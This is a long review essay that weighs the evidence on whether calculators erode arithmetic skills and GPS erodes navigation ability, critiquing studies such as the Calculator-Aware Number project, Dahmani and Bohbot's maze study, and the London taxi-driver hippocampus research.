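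Kmicikewycz concluded that calculators "can help kids who already have a strong foundation in basic skills", according to Vanderbilt University (2008). The experiment supports only the slightly weaker claim that calculators did those children no harm. It also didn't compare children who worked by hand first with children who used calculators first. Suydam had already concluded in 1979 that calculators were harmless if pupils had learned the basics first. That advice is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from one lesson's practice and from trials in which most children were learning the basics by hand anyway.

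### Dropping the standard written methods

The Calculator-Aware Number project in England, which Hilary Shuard began directing in 1986, gave children calculators from the age of six and did not teach them the standard written methods. It ran until 1992, including a continuation project. Foxman and Duffin describe children who met decimals and negative numbers much earlier than usual, worked with more realistic numbers and became good at mental arithmetic.

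This project comes closer than the ordinary trials to showing what happens when a calculator takes over part of arithmetic. Children who were never taught long division presumably never acquired the standard method, but this was by design, and Plunkett would not have considered it a serious loss. Teachers still encouraged mental arithmetic, the kind of practice that matters most for remembering number facts.

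The evidence has weaknesses. Duffin was the English project's own evaluator, and the project lacked the comparison groups needed for an objective judgement. A similar Australian project, from 1990 to 1994, included classes without calculators and tracked children's progress, and its results were very similar. But both projects relied on a limited number of schools whose teachers moved to a more open-ended style. The children might have done well mostly because of this teaching, and only a little because of the calculators.

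Foxman and Duffin conclude that there are two proven ways to make children good with numbers. One is to develop mental calculation before allowing calculators, and the other is to develop mental calculation and calculator use together, as the English project did. Neither was widely used in Britain in 1997. They also warn that other schools could not expect the same results without the guidance the project's teachers received.

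### Comparing countries, generations and adults

Comparing countries that use calculators a lot with countries that don't is another way to look for long-term effects that short trials might miss. A 1991 study tested 13-year-olds in 20 countries and 9-year-olds in 14. Foxman and Duffin see little or no correlation overall between a country's calculator use and its mathematics results. Switzerland and Korea, which kept calculators out of classrooms until fairly late in secondary school, did very well, while England and the United States, which allowed them freely, had low scores in number work. But France and the former Soviet Union also scored well, and they did not ban calculators.

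Such comparisons are hard to interpret because countries also differ in their curriculum and in how they train teachers. National policy is a poor guide to what children do, since many primary teachers in England were free to use calculators and chose not to. The age at which pupils are tested can also mislead. In the 1995 round of international tests, high-scoring Singapore and Hong Kong appeared to use calculators heavily in Grade 8, but they first introduced them in that grade. Pupils there had learned arithmetic without calculators, so their scores are not evidence about learning with them.

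The effect of calculators is also hard to isolate by comparing English children over time. England's scores in number work were already low in 1981, before schools generally had calculators, so calculators cannot have caused those low scores. Between 1982 and 1987, calculators became much more common and number scores fell further. But scores in probability and statistics rose over the same period, so schools may have moved teaching time from number work to those topics.

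Surveys of individual pupils consistently find the opposite pattern, with those who score higher in number work having more experience with calculators. Foxman and Duffin suggest that children from richer families may have had more access to them. This is another selection effect, but it could make calculators look better than they are instead of worse.

The National Mathematics Advisory Panel noted that American fourth-graders' mathematics scores on the national assessment had improved considerably over the previous 15 years and had just reached a record high. Eighth-graders' scores had improved somewhat, and twelfth-graders' had not improved at all. These scores cover mathematics as a whole, so arithmetic skills could have weakened even where scores rose.

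Many adults have trouble with everyday calculations. Research from 2007, cited by the panel, found that 58 per cent of American adults could not work out a 10 per cent tip, 71 per cent could not calculate miles per gallon, and 78 per cent could not explain how to compute the interest on a loan. There is no earlier test of the same people for comparison, so we cannot tell from these figures whether their skills had declined or whether calculators were to blame.

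The questions also aren't mainly about skills that a calculator takes over. Finding a 10 per cent tip means moving a decimal point one place, and someone who doesn't know that may not know which keys to press either. With fuel economy, the main difficulty may be knowing to divide the miles by the gallons. A better way to test for decay would be to find adults who were once good at written division, find out how much they had relied on calculators since, and ask them to divide 4,368 by 26 on paper.

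## What people learn of a place when GPS guides them

A driver following GPS across a strange town is usually just trying to arrive, unlike a child using a calculator in class, who is supposed to be learning arithmetic. But people normally learn something about a place by travelling through it. Most GPS experiments test how much people learn on a single trip, so they measure non-encoding (failing to learn something in the first place) rather than skill decay (losing a skill one already had).

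### What guidance takes over

A walker finding her way unaided has to choose a direction at each junction, watch for landmarks such as a church on a corner, and keep track of her position. With turn-by-turn guidance, the device picks the route, shows her position and announces each turn, so she doesn't need to do any of these.

There are two main explanations for why people guided by GPS might learn less of a place. Sugimoto, Kusumi and colleagues (2021), in *Online mobile map effect*, cite earlier work suggesting that people learn the layout of a place by deciding where to go, not merely by moving through it. Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Using spontaneous eye blink-related brain activity to investigate cognitive load*, also emphasise attention, since people looking at a screen see less of the street. Spoken directions should help a lot if the screen is the main problem, but much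 less if the problem is that people no longer make decisions.

Researchers measure environmental knowledge, wayfinding and sense of direction, and the results don't always match. To test environmental knowledge, they ask people to recognise photographs of landmarks, recall which way they turned, point towards places out of sight or draw a map. To test wayfinding, they record how far people travel, how long they take and how often they go wrong. They usually measure sense of direction, which is how well people can orient themselves, by asking people to rate their own ability. A common questionnaire has 15 statements, such as "I very easily get lost in a new city", which people rate from 1 to 7.

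### GPS and paper maps

*Don't ditch your paper maps just yet* (Jarrett, 2008) describes a well-known experiment that Toru Ishikawa and colleagues published in 2008, in which 66 people walked to six places in a city. Each route was 157 to 325 yards long and had three turns. Twenty-two people used a phone with GPS and 23 used a paper map. The other 21 first followed a researcher along the routes, then had to find the way themselves.

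The GPS users walked further and stopped more often than both other groups. They also walked more slowly than the people who had followed a researcher, judged directions less accurately and drew less accurate maps. Jarrett writes that the GPS users' maps were also worse than the paper-map users' maps. But the paper's abstract, which Nova (2008) quotes in *GPS versus maps versus direct experience*, reports poorer maps and direction judgements only in comparison with the people who had followed a researcher. Those people had an advantage because they walked each route twice.

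Ishikawa's team thought the results might be partly explained by unfamiliar technology and a small screen that could not always show both the walker and the destination. They also suspected that the constantly updating display led people to stare at it. Phones have since improved and become more familiar. Yet Miola and colleagues report that when Ishikawa compared a mobile tool with a paper map again in 2019, people using the tool still took longer, walked further, stopped more and strayed more often. Their estimates of direction were no worse, so this experiment gives no clear sign that they had learned less about the layout.

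An earlier experiment by Stefan Münzer and colleagues found a much bigger difference. According to the extract that Nova (2006) published in *Navigation Assistance and Spatial Learning*, people using paper maps remembered the route almost perfectly, while people with navigation assistance learned "virtually nothing" about the layout. The assisted group may still have learned the route as a series of turns. Map users may also do better partly because they study the layout on the map, not only because they have to find their own way.

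### Finding the way back without help

Sugimoto and colleagues tested more directly what people can do once the tool is gone. Twenty young adults walked two routes of about a kilometre through a residential part of Kyoto, one with Google Maps on a phone and the other with a paper map. The phone showed their position and the route but gave no turn-by-turn instructions. After each walk, they had to return to the start without any map. They did not know this before the first walk but could have guessed it before the second.

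| | Kept to the route with the map | Kept to the route on the way back without it |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphone map | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Paper map | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Walkers did slightly better while using the phone but worse afterwards without it. They also named fewer landmarks after using the phone, an average of three compared with four, but recognised photographs of the route about equally well. They felt just as confident about the walk back whether or not they had used the phone, so they don't seem to have noticed that they had learned less with it.

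The result depends on a few people and only just reached statistical significance. The maps also differed in scale as well as technology. The paper map was about 1:2,000 and the phone's was about 1:8,000, so streets looked four times as large on paper unless people zoomed in on the phone. People who zoomed in and out more had much more trouble on the way back. Zooming may have distracted them, or people who were already struggling may have zoomed more.

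People can learn quite a lot while using a digital map. In *The development of landmark, route, and survey knowledge*, Ying, Hilton and colleagues (2025) had 45 adults follow a route through a Zurich neighbourhood on three days within a week, using a tablet that showed the route and their position. After the first walk, they remembered the right action at 54 per cent of the landmarks, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Their direction estimates were off by 51 degrees on average, compared with 90 degrees for guessing. By the third day, they remembered 67 per cent of the actions, and their direction errors had fallen to 39 degrees.

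These walkers knew they would be tested, unlike most people following a phone. They also walked back without the map before the test, and probably learned some of the route then. Each person followed an experimenter along a second route without a map, but Ying and colleagues left the comparison between the two routes for later analysis. Their results therefore show that people learn with a digital map, but not whether they would have learned more without it.

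### What the screen shows and how much people look at it

Hejtmánek, Oravcová and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial knowledge impairment after GPS guided navigation*, tracked the eyes of people exploring a virtual town with a GPS-like map. The more time people spent looking at the map, the worse they were afterwards at pointing to places and at placing and naming them on a map. They also took longer paths when they navigated without guidance. Differences in the cognitive skills the researchers tested did not explain this.

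The link between looking at the map more and learning less fits the idea that screens distract people from their surroundings, but the researchers did not control how long each person looked. Less confident navigators looked at the map more, and they might have learned less anyway. A cognitive test may not measure everything that makes someone a poor navigator.

*Navigation assistance* (Münzer, Zimmer and Baus, 2012) reports two experiments that varied what the screen showed. High-school students visiting a university campus for the first time took a tour with a navigation device. In the first experiment, with 84 students, some saw directions on an eye-level view of the path, while others saw them on a view that also showed the layout of the campus. The researchers recorded how often students left the route, then tested their memory of it and asked them to estimate directions and sketch a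 map.

Students with the eye-level display followed the route more accurately than those with the wider view, but learned less about the layout. In the second experiment, 48 students saw directions on sections of a map, which either kept north at the top or rotated as the student turned. Both kinds helped students stay on the route. Visual-spatial working memory, the ability to hold images and positions in mind, also explained a considerable part of the differences in students' wayfinding and learning.

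Every student had a device, so these experiments compare ways of giving directions and do not measure the effect of GPS itself. They suggest that some of the loss comes from the design of the display. A device that shows only the next turn is easy to follow but gives the walker little information about the layout of the place.

### The pooled results

Miola and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and had enough data to pool 18 of them. Negative correlations mean that GPS use went with worse results.

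| Measure | Average correlation (*r*) | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental knowledge | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Wayfinding | +0.07 | −0.28 to +0.41 |

Results from the experiments on environmental knowledge vary more than the average suggests. Of the six experiments that compared groups, two found that GPS users did worse, two found no difference, and two found that they did better on at least one measure. One of those last two experiments let people use GPS during the test. In the other, GPS users drew more paths on their maps than people who had asked for directions, but not more landmarks.

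All five correlational studies found that people who used GPS more knew less about the places they were tested on. The studies included Hejtmánek's experiment and surveys of everyday habits, such as one by Dahmani and Bohbot. Some of these links could arise because people who have more trouble learning places choose to use GPS more.

Most studies of GPS use and sense of direction asked people to rate both their GPS use and their own ability. People who thought they were poor navigators tended to report using GPS more. They may want the reassurance, or years of relying on GPS may have made them less sure of themselves.

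The wayfinding average is close to zero, but it mostly reflects how well people find their way with GPS, because eight of the nine experiments tested people with it switched on. It therefore doesn't show that GPS leaves their unaided ability unharmed. In six of those eight experiments, GPS users did better than people with a map, a compass, directions from others or no help at all, and the two exceptions were Ishikawa's.

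The average effect of +0.07 is too imprecise to be much use, even as a measure of assisted performance. For two groups of equal size, the confidence interval runs from a *d* of about −0.6 to about +0.9, so the true average could be anything from a moderate harm to a large benefit. The experiments' tasks ranged from driving on real roads to escaping a virtual maze, so there may be no single effect of GPS on wayfinding to estimate.

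All but one of the wayfinding experiments tested people while they were using GPS. The exception tested them before and after three months with GPS glasses and found no effect. The review's 23 studies do not include Sugimoto's experiment in Kyoto, although it tested whether people could find their way back without a map, which is the kind of evidence the review lacks.

Miola and colleagues rated 16 of the studies, or 69 per cent, as having a moderate or high risk of bias. Only seven of the 11 experiments reported assigning people at random, and ten gave no information on how reliable their measures were. The ratings may be somewhat harsh, because the reviewers used a checklist from health research that they acknowledge doesn't fit psychology experiments perfectly.

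### Displays that help people learn a place

Putting landmarks on the map can reduce the loss. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people walked through three virtual cities with a mobile map that showed three, five or seven buildings along the route. They were better at recognising landmarks and remembering which way to turn with five buildings than with three. Seven buildings gave no further improvement, and brain recordings suggested that using them took more mental effort. The participants knew that they had to remember landmarks, so the benefit might be smaller for someone who just wants to reach a meeting.

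Spoken directions leave people free to look around. In *Navigating by Design* (Liu, Zhang and Sun, 2025), 75 students drove an eight-kilometre route twice in a driving simulator with visual directions, spoken directions or both. They then drove it again without help.

| Directions while learning | Turns remembered, out of 9 | All junctions remembered, out of 25 | Order of scenes, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
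| Visual | 3.3 | 15.5 | 17.3 |
| Spoken | 4.3 | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Both | 4.2 | 18.2 | 15.0 |

Students who only heard directions did better on all three measures than those who only saw them. Adding a visual display to the spoken directions did not clearly help or harm memory of the route, but students given both were barely better than chance at judging which of two scenes came first. The kind of directions made no significant difference to how well students recognised individual scenes.

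These results support the idea that screens distract people, and they fit the small driving experiment described earlier, in which people given minimal spoken directions learned a route better than people using GPS. But even the students who only heard directions got fewer than half of the turns right after two trips, so looking at a screen is unlikely to be the whole problem. The experiment had no group without guidance, so it can't show how much of the remaining difficulty came from letting a device make the decisions. The students who had used a visual display also had to adjust to being tested without it, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

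Newer systems use AI to choose landmarks. *Navig-AI-tion* (2026) describes a test of landmark-based directions written by AI, with and without spatial audio, which makes sounds seem to come from a particular direction. Twelve people, mostly software engineers, walked shorter distances with the audio than without it. They liked distinctive landmarks but found common ones confusing. The shorter walks are another example of people doing better with a tool's help, and don't show that they learned more about the area.

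In *LandmarkLens*, Li, Sechayk and colleagues (2026) tried to teach poor navigators to notice what good navigators notice. They first compared ten people who rated their sense of direction highly with ten who rated it poorly, using virtual reality made from street photographs of Tokyo. The good navigators looked around more widely and mentioned wayfinding signs about three times as often. The poor navigators were more likely to mention things that might soon be gone, such as parked bikes. The researchers then used an AI model to pick out lasting, distinctive landmarks, which they circled in the scene and showed alongside ordinary directions.

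Eight poor navigators tried this system on one virtual route and ordinary directions on another. They judged correctly whether a photograph came from the route 79 per cent of the time with the circles and 65 per cent without them. These figures exclude one person whose results were very different from the others'. The circles vanished after she looked at them for two seconds, and she said she had been clearing them without paying attention to where she was going.

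The test also favoured the system, because every photograph of the route came from a spot where the system had circled something. With the circles, people were no better at remembering which way they had turned, and their sketches of the route were no more accurate. The trip took nearly six and a half minutes with the circles and just under four without them, so people may have recognised more scenes partly because they had spent longer looking.

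## Whether years of GPS use weaken the ability to navigate

Someone who learns little about a town because they followed GPS can still learn the next town without it. The larger worry is that years of following GPS weaken the ability to navigate, so that regular users navigate badly even without it. To test this, researchers have to put people in an unfamiliar place without GPS and compare those who have used it a lot with those who haven't.

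Dahmani and Bohbot's *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020) is the best-known study of this question and the basis for many of the popular warnings. They tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, and retested 13 of them about three years later. They concluded that using GPS leads to a decline in spatial memory.

### Two mazes and two ways of remembering a route

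People can remember a route in two main ways. They can use a spatial memory strategy, learning where landmarks lie relative to one another, which helps them whichever direction they come from. Or they can learn a series of actions, such as turning left at the church and then taking the second right, which is called a stimulus-response strategy. Earlier research ties spatial memory strategies to the hippocampus and stimulus-response strategies to the caudate nucleus, a brain region involved in habits. Following GPS resembles a stimulus-response strategy, so Dahmani and Bohbot expected heavy users to rely on that strategy even without the device.

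Both strategies work on a familiar drive. To tell them apart, the researchers used two virtual mazes, each ending with a change that causes errors for people who rely on one of the strategies.

In the first maze, 12 paths lead away from a central platform, with mountains, pyramids and a pond in the distance. The player sees two neighbouring paths at a time and has to learn which one has an object at the end. One player might remember that the object is slightly to the right of the pyramids, while another might remember to go left on seeing the pyramids. The researchers then pair the paths differently without moving the objects, so that path 3, which used to appear with path 4, now appears with path 2. The first player can still find the right path, but going left may now take the second player down the wrong one. This test, called a probe, has four pairs of paths and a top score of four.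 Players take it twice, and the second attempt also shows whether they learned from their mistakes in the first.

The second maze has eight paths. Barriers block four of them while the player collects objects from the other four. The barriers then disappear, and the player has to visit only the paths that were blocked. Once the player has learned to do this without mistakes, the researchers raise a wall that hides the scenery. People who relied on landmarks then make more errors, while those who memorised a pattern, such as "straight ahead, then skip one", can still use it. Players also draw a map of the maze and explain how they solved it. The researchers score each explanation from zero, for a learned pattern without landmarks, to three, for a spatial memory strategy using several landmarks.

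These scores reflect both what people choose to do and what they can do. A player who memorises a pattern can solve the second maze perfectly and still get a strategy score of zero. Dahmani and Bohbot tried to separate habit from ability by looking only at the 17 people who had used a spatial memory strategy. Among them, those with more GPS experience noticed fewer landmarks (*r* = −0.37). Their other results were in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

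### What the first tests found

Dahmani and Bohbot interviewed people to estimate their lifetime hours of GPS use, and used separate questionnaires to ask how often they relied on GPS and how dependent on it they felt.

People with more lifetime hours of GPS use did worse on five of the 11 maze measures. They used and noticed fewer landmarks, drew poorer maps, relied less on spatial memory strategies and scored lower on the first probe. The correlations ranged from −0.20 to −0.26, so GPS hours accounted for about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in each score. But people with more GPS hours took no longer to learn either maze. Total driving experience was not clearly linked to the scores, so the GPS result was probably not just an effect of time spent driving.

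The other two measures of GPS use were each significantly related to fewer maze scores, just two of the 11, and mostly different ones. People who felt more dependent on GPS did worse on the second probe (−0.33) but no worse on the first (+0.01). People with more lifetime hours of GPS use did worse on the first probe but no worse on the second.

### The 13 people who came back

The researchers had not planned a follow-up, and by the time they arranged one, many of the participants, mostly undergraduates, had moved away or could not be reached. The 13 who returned had not differed detectably from the others at the start. The table shows their follow-up correlations for six of the maze measures, adjusted for their starting scores and earlier GPS habits. An asterisk marks the results that Dahmani and Bohbot counted as significant.

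| Change in maze score | Correlation with hours of GPS use since the first test | Correlation with increase in GPS reliance |
|---|---|---|
| First probe | +0.05 | −0.33 |
| Second probe | −0.68* | −0.47* |
| Map drawing | −0.52* | −0.64* |
| Strategy score | −0.27 | +0.19 |
| Landmarks used | −0.32* | −0.01 |
| Landmarks noticed | −0.57 | −0.67* |

Some of these correlations are large, but with 13 people they are very imprecise. The interval around −0.68 runs from −0.91 to −0.10, so the true relationship could be nearly perfect or almost absent. A correlation with change in scores also doesn't show that heavy users got worse, because it would look the same if their scores had stayed level while lighter users improved on their second visit to the mazes. Everyone in the follow-up had used GPS, so there was no group without it for comparison.

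The researchers used bootstrapping to decide which results were significant. A computer randomly resampled the people in the study 1,000 times, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the correlation each time. The spread of those correlations gave the confidence interval. This method can give odd results with so few people. In the table, a correlation of −0.32 counts as significant but one of −0.57 does not.

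The researchers also used one-tailed intervals, which test only for harm and not for benefit. They had predicted harm, which is the usual justification, but a one-tailed test makes it easier to reach significance. In an ordinary two-tailed test of 50 people, a correlation has to be about 0.28 or larger in either direction to be significant. Of the nine significant results from the first round, only the −0.33 for felt dependence would remain significant. In the follow-up, the threshold would be about 0.6, so the −0.68 would still be significant but the −0.52 for map drawing would not.

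Dahmani and Bohbot marked 16 of the 55 correlations in the paper's main table as significant. If GPS had no effect, about three should reach significance by chance. But the 55 results overlap heavily, because they come from the same 50 people and one of the scores is the sum of the two probes. A few unusual participants could therefore produce several significant results at once.

The researchers did not adjust for the number of tests, because they consider resampling methods such as bootstrapping to have an "inherent correction for multiple comparisons". Some resampling methods do correct for this, by resampling all the results together and working out how large the biggest one would be by chance. An interval around a single correlation does not, so 55 such intervals still give 55 chances of a fluke. Resampling also can't make up for a small sample, since it only reuses the same 13 people.

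### Whether poor navigators chose GPS

Even a solid correlation could arise because people with weaker spatial memory choose to use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot thought this unlikely. They reasoned that if poor navigators were using GPS to compensate, heavy users should rate their own sense of direction lower. These ratings had almost no relationship with lifetime hours of use (*r* = 0.07) or with reliance (−0.01). The ratings were strongly related to felt dependence (−0.58), so the researchers adjusted for them when analysing that measure.

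This argument works only if people's ratings of their sense of direction reflect the abilities that the mazes test, and in this study they mostly didn't. The ratings had no significant link with any score on the second maze. In the first maze, people who rated their sense of direction highly learned faster but did worse on the second probe (−0.28). Dahmani and Bohbot suggest that these people were overconfident and slow to adapt, and that the second maze showed no link because nearly everyone did well on it. They may be right, but then someone could have a weak spatial memory without knowing it. That person might use GPS a lot simply because it improves their journeys, and still rate their sense of direction as average.

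This problem is worse in the follow-up. The researchers found no significant link between how much people used GPS and whether they lost confidence in their sense of direction over the three years. But the interval around that correlation ran from −0.92 to +0.98, so the data are consistent with almost any correlation.

They also pointed out that the greater the GPS use, the steeper the decline in spatial memory. This could be because GPS caused the harm, or because people turned to GPS as their navigation got worse. They argued more persuasively that ordinary ageing is an unlikely explanation, since the participants were healthy young adults whose scores on general tests of memory and reasoning did not change. They cautioned against strong conclusions and called for a larger study.

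### Larger studies

In *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024) tested about 820 Americans with an average age of 26. They used Sea Hero Quest, a mobile game in which players study a map with numbered checkpoints, close it, and steer a boat to each checkpoint from memory. Shorter routes earn better scores. In earlier research, people who did well on the game's harder levels also found their way better on real streets in London and Paris.

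People who relied more on GPS did no worse. The coefficient was −0.03, with an interval from −0.08 to +0.03. Shorter distances are better, so the estimate very slightly favours GPS users. Yavuz and colleagues calculated that they had a 98 per cent chance of detecting an effect that explained about 3 per cent of the variation in scores, which is less than the 4 per cent that a correlation of −0.2 would explain. The game was sensitive enough to detect some differences, since people who spent more hours a week playing video games did better. This was probably not just because they were used to the controls, as they had no advantage on the tutorial level, which requires hardly any navigation.

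The paper has some inconsistencies, none of which changes the main result. It gives the number of participants as both 822 and 817, and the GPS coefficient as both −0.03 and −0.02. It also describes the sex difference in the effect of GPS reliance as non-significant in one place and significant but very small in another.

The contrast with the Montreal study is smaller than it first appears. Yavuz and colleagues used the same questionnaire on GPS reliance, minus one question, and in Montreal the answers were significantly related to only two of the 11 maze scores. The tests also differed. Sea Hero Quest players learn a place from a map, and the levels that Yavuz and colleagues chose had few landmarks, while solving the Montreal mazes depends on noticing scenery. Years of GPS use could make people less observant without making them worse at remembering a map.

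The 895 British drivers in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* had an average age of 71. Most would have learned to find their way long before GPS became common, so any decline it caused would mean losing a skill they already had. They took tests of orientation in a virtual supermarket and of memory for pictures. Those who used GPS more rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on the tests. Drivers who kept GPS on throughout their journeys, even on familiar routes, scored slightly better on average than non-users on one of the orientation tests. However, the difference was not significant, and these drivers included more men and more of the younger participants.

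The researchers suggest that people who learned to navigate before GPS may keep their skills no matter how much they use GPS now. But about a third of the GPS users in the study said they rarely turned it on, and only 2 per cent used it on every drive. GPS users also drove more miles a year than non-users and went farther from home, so they may have had more practice in unfamiliar places.

Topete and colleagues did find a link with an objective test. Of the 249 people who answered their questionnaires, only 61, mostly students, took the test. They followed set routes past eight buildings on a virtual university campus, then pointed towards buildings they couldn't see and placed all eight on a blank map. People who felt more need for GPS did worse (*r* = −0.34, with a 99 per cent interval from −0.60 to −0.01). Those who reported using turn-by-turn directions more also tended to do worse (−0.23),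 but not significantly. With only 61 people, the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

Topete and colleagues also describe two studies from 2019 that linked more GPS use to worse results on objective tests. Ishikawa found that people who had used in-car navigation more over the years were worse at finding their way and remembering routes, even after allowing for their sense of direction and spatial aptitude, but his navigation test had only three trials. Ruginski's team used the same virtual campus and found that GPS users did worse, apparently because they were weaker at mentally rotating objects and imagining other viewpoints. However, that team measured GPS use with a single question, and Topete and colleagues did not find the same links between GPS dependence and these two abilities.

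### What counts as using GPS a lot

One reason for the conflicting results is that researchers have measured GPS use in different ways.

| Study | People tested | Measure of GPS use | Link with worse objective navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahmani and Bohbot | 50 | Lifetime hours | On 5 of 11 maze scores |
| Dahmani and Bohbot | 50 | Reliance (how often people use it) | On 2 of 11 maze scores |
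| Dahmani and Bohbot | 50 | Felt dependence | On 2 of 11 maze scores |
| Yavuz and colleagues | About 820 | Reliance | None |
| *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* | 895 | How often people use it when driving | None |
| Topete and colleagues | 61 | Felt dependence | Yes (*r* = −0.34) |
| Topete and colleagues | 61 | Use of turn-by-turn directions | Not significant (*r* = −0.23) |

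Of the measures of GPS use, how dependent people feel on it is the most likely to be related to poor navigation, whether or not GPS does any harm. *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses* describes the Montreal dependence questionnaire as asking whether people feel anxious driving without GPS and tend to get lost without it. Someone who says she easily gets lost in new places without GPS is describing her navigation as much as her use of the device. Topete and colleagues used a different questionnaire that also measured perceived need for GPS, and people who reported more need tended to rate their own sense of direction lower (a correlation of −0.56).

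Hours of GPS use have a different weakness as a measure, because they depend partly on how much a person travels. A sales representative with an excellent sense of direction may use GPS all day to find new addresses, while someone who gets lost easily may hardly drive. Few people can accurately recall their lifetime hours of use, and random errors in their estimates would usually make a real effect look smaller.

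Asking people how often they use GPS avoids some of this, but it doesn't show what they use it for. In the survey by Topete and colleagues, people used it most often for journey times and traffic, which even someone who knows the city well can't work out from memory. They also said they used GPS less in places they knew better. A driver who checks for delays every morning and then takes her own route might get the same score as someone who follows every instruction, although only the second has given up practice at navigating.

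So far, studies have most consistently found links between GPS use and poorer navigation when their questions about GPS were closest to asking people whether they navigate badly. The two largest studies had people report how often they used GPS and found no link with objective navigation performance. If everyday GPS use weakens navigation ability, the average effect is probably small. Heavy users of turn-by-turn directions may lose more, and large surveys that don't separate them from everyone else could miss that loss.

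### Three months with GPS glasses

Researchers can avoid the problem of who chooses GPS by assigning people to use it or not. Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018) came close to doing this in *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses*. They asked 17 people in the Czech Republic to navigate with smart glasses that displayed GPS directions, for at least three hours a week over about three months. Another 16 people avoided GPS when walking and were encouraged to explore new places. Both groups had brain scans and took a navigation test in a virtual city before and after.

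The researchers did not assign people at random. They put those most willing to wear the device in the glasses group and others, such as people who already wore ordinary glasses, in the comparison group. The two groups were similar in age, sex and education, but they may have differed in other ways that affected the results.

After three months, the glasses group's ability to find its way around the virtual city without a map had not changed detectably. The group had become slightly better at pointing back to the starting place, but only while a GPS-like map was on the screen.

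The brain scans showed some differences in connectivity, which measures how closely activity in two brain regions rises and falls together. On average, connections between the hippocampus and several other regions weakened in the glasses group and strengthened in the comparison group. The researchers examined 122 connections and found differences in 15, when chance alone would produce about six. None of the 15 was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The two groups had also differed in connectivity before anyone put on the glasses, and the comparison group's exploring might explain why its connections strengthened.

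The glasses were unreliable and often uncomfortable, so people used them less than the researchers had hoped. They averaged 33 hours of GPS use over the three months, including about 15 hours of walking or cycling with the glasses on. That may be too little to weaken a skill people have practised since childhood. The result makes a rapid loss of navigation ability less likely, but provides little evidence about the effects of ten years of daily use.

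### Whether GPS shrinks the hippocampus

The claim that GPS shrinks the brain rests partly on a guess. There is good evidence that intensive navigation enlarges part of the hippocampus, and some evidence that the hippocampus is less engaged when people follow instructions. The guess is that years of this reduced activity leave the hippocampus smaller, which might in turn raise the risk of dementia.

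The evidence on growth comes from London taxi drivers. In 2000, Eleanor Maguire and colleagues compared licensed drivers with other people. According to *Occupational Neuroplasticity in the Human Brain*, the drivers had a larger posterior (rear) hippocampus and a smaller anterior (front) one, and both differences were greater in those who had driven taxis longer. But the drivers were scanned only once, so the study could not rule out that people with an unusual hippocampus were more likely to become taxi drivers and stay in the job.

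Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, scanned trainee London taxi drivers before and after training. To get a licence, trainees have to memorise about 25,000 streets and thousands of places of interest, which usually takes three to four years. The researchers first tested 79 male trainees and 31 men who were not training. Of the trainees, 39 who qualified and 20 who failed or gave up came back for a second scan.

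At the start, the researchers found no differences in brain scans, memory or intelligence between the men who would go on to qualify, those who wouldn't and those who weren't training. By the end, the posterior hippocampus had grown only in the men who qualified. They had studied for about 35 hours a week, compared with 17 for the trainees who didn't qualify, so a visible change seems to take a great deal of learning.

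This is strong evidence that navigation can change an adult brain, but gains from intensive training don't show how much people lose when they stop navigating for themselves. The men who were not memorising London showed no significant shrinkage over about three years, and neither did the trainees who failed.

The nearest thing to evidence of shrinkage comes from retired taxi drivers. Woollett and Maguire mention earlier work that found the opposite pattern in this group, and took this as a hint that the changes may reverse once drivers stop needing their mental map. If so, the posterior hippocampus would be returning towards its normal size after expanding. That is different from GPS shrinking an ordinary person's hippocampus below its normal size.

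A larger posterior hippocampus may also have drawbacks. In *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory* (2009), the same two researchers found that taxi drivers knew more about London's landmarks than other people but were worse at forming and retaining certain new associations. The trainees who qualified in the later study also became worse than the comparison group at redrawing a complicated figure from memory after half an hour.

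*Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future* (Javadi, Emo and colleagues, 2017) reports brain activity in people navigating with and without guidance. Twenty-four people learned the layout of Soho, in central London, from study materials and a two-hour walking tour. The next day, they lay in a scanner and watched ten films of journeys through the same streets. In five films, they had to decide which way to go at each junction to reach a destination. In the other five, the researchers told them which button to press.

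When people were navigating, activity in their right posterior hippocampus rose as they entered a street with more connections than the last one and fell as they entered a street with fewer. The researchers found no significant relationship of this kind when people were following instructions. The hippocampus seems to track possible routes more when people have to choose one than when they are told where to go.

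Fajnerová and colleagues cite a UPI.com headline, "GPS navigation turns off part of the brain", that goes well beyond what Javadi and colleagues found. Their finding was that hippocampal activity stopped following the layout of the streets, not that it stopped altogether. Nobody used a GPS device, and the participants already knew the area, unlike most people who turn on GPS in a strange town. A change in activity during a film of about four and a half minutes also can't show what happens to the size of the hippocampus over years. Many activities engage the hippocampus less than navigation does, and people don't usually worry that those activities shrink it.

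Dahmani and Bohbot chose their mazes because earlier studies had linked performance on them to activity and grey matter in the hippocampus. They suggested that heavy GPS use "may negatively impact the integrity of the hippocampus" and asked for research on this possibility, but did not scan anyone's brain themselves. Fajnerová's team scanned people who used GPS, but measured connectivity rather than volume.

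### Taxi drivers and Alzheimer's disease

A study of death certificates drew attention to the suggestion that GPS might increase the risk of dementia. *Alzheimer's disease mortality among taxi and ambulance drivers* (Patel, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 443 occupations in the United States, using deaths from 2020 to 2022. Epocrates' *Lower Alzheimer's disease mortality observed among taxi and ambulance drivers* reports that Alzheimer's disease caused 1.03 per cent of deaths among taxi drivers and 0.91 per cent among ambulance drivers, compared with 3.88 per cent across all occupations. The share was not similarly low among bus drivers and aircraft pilots, who mostly follow set routes.

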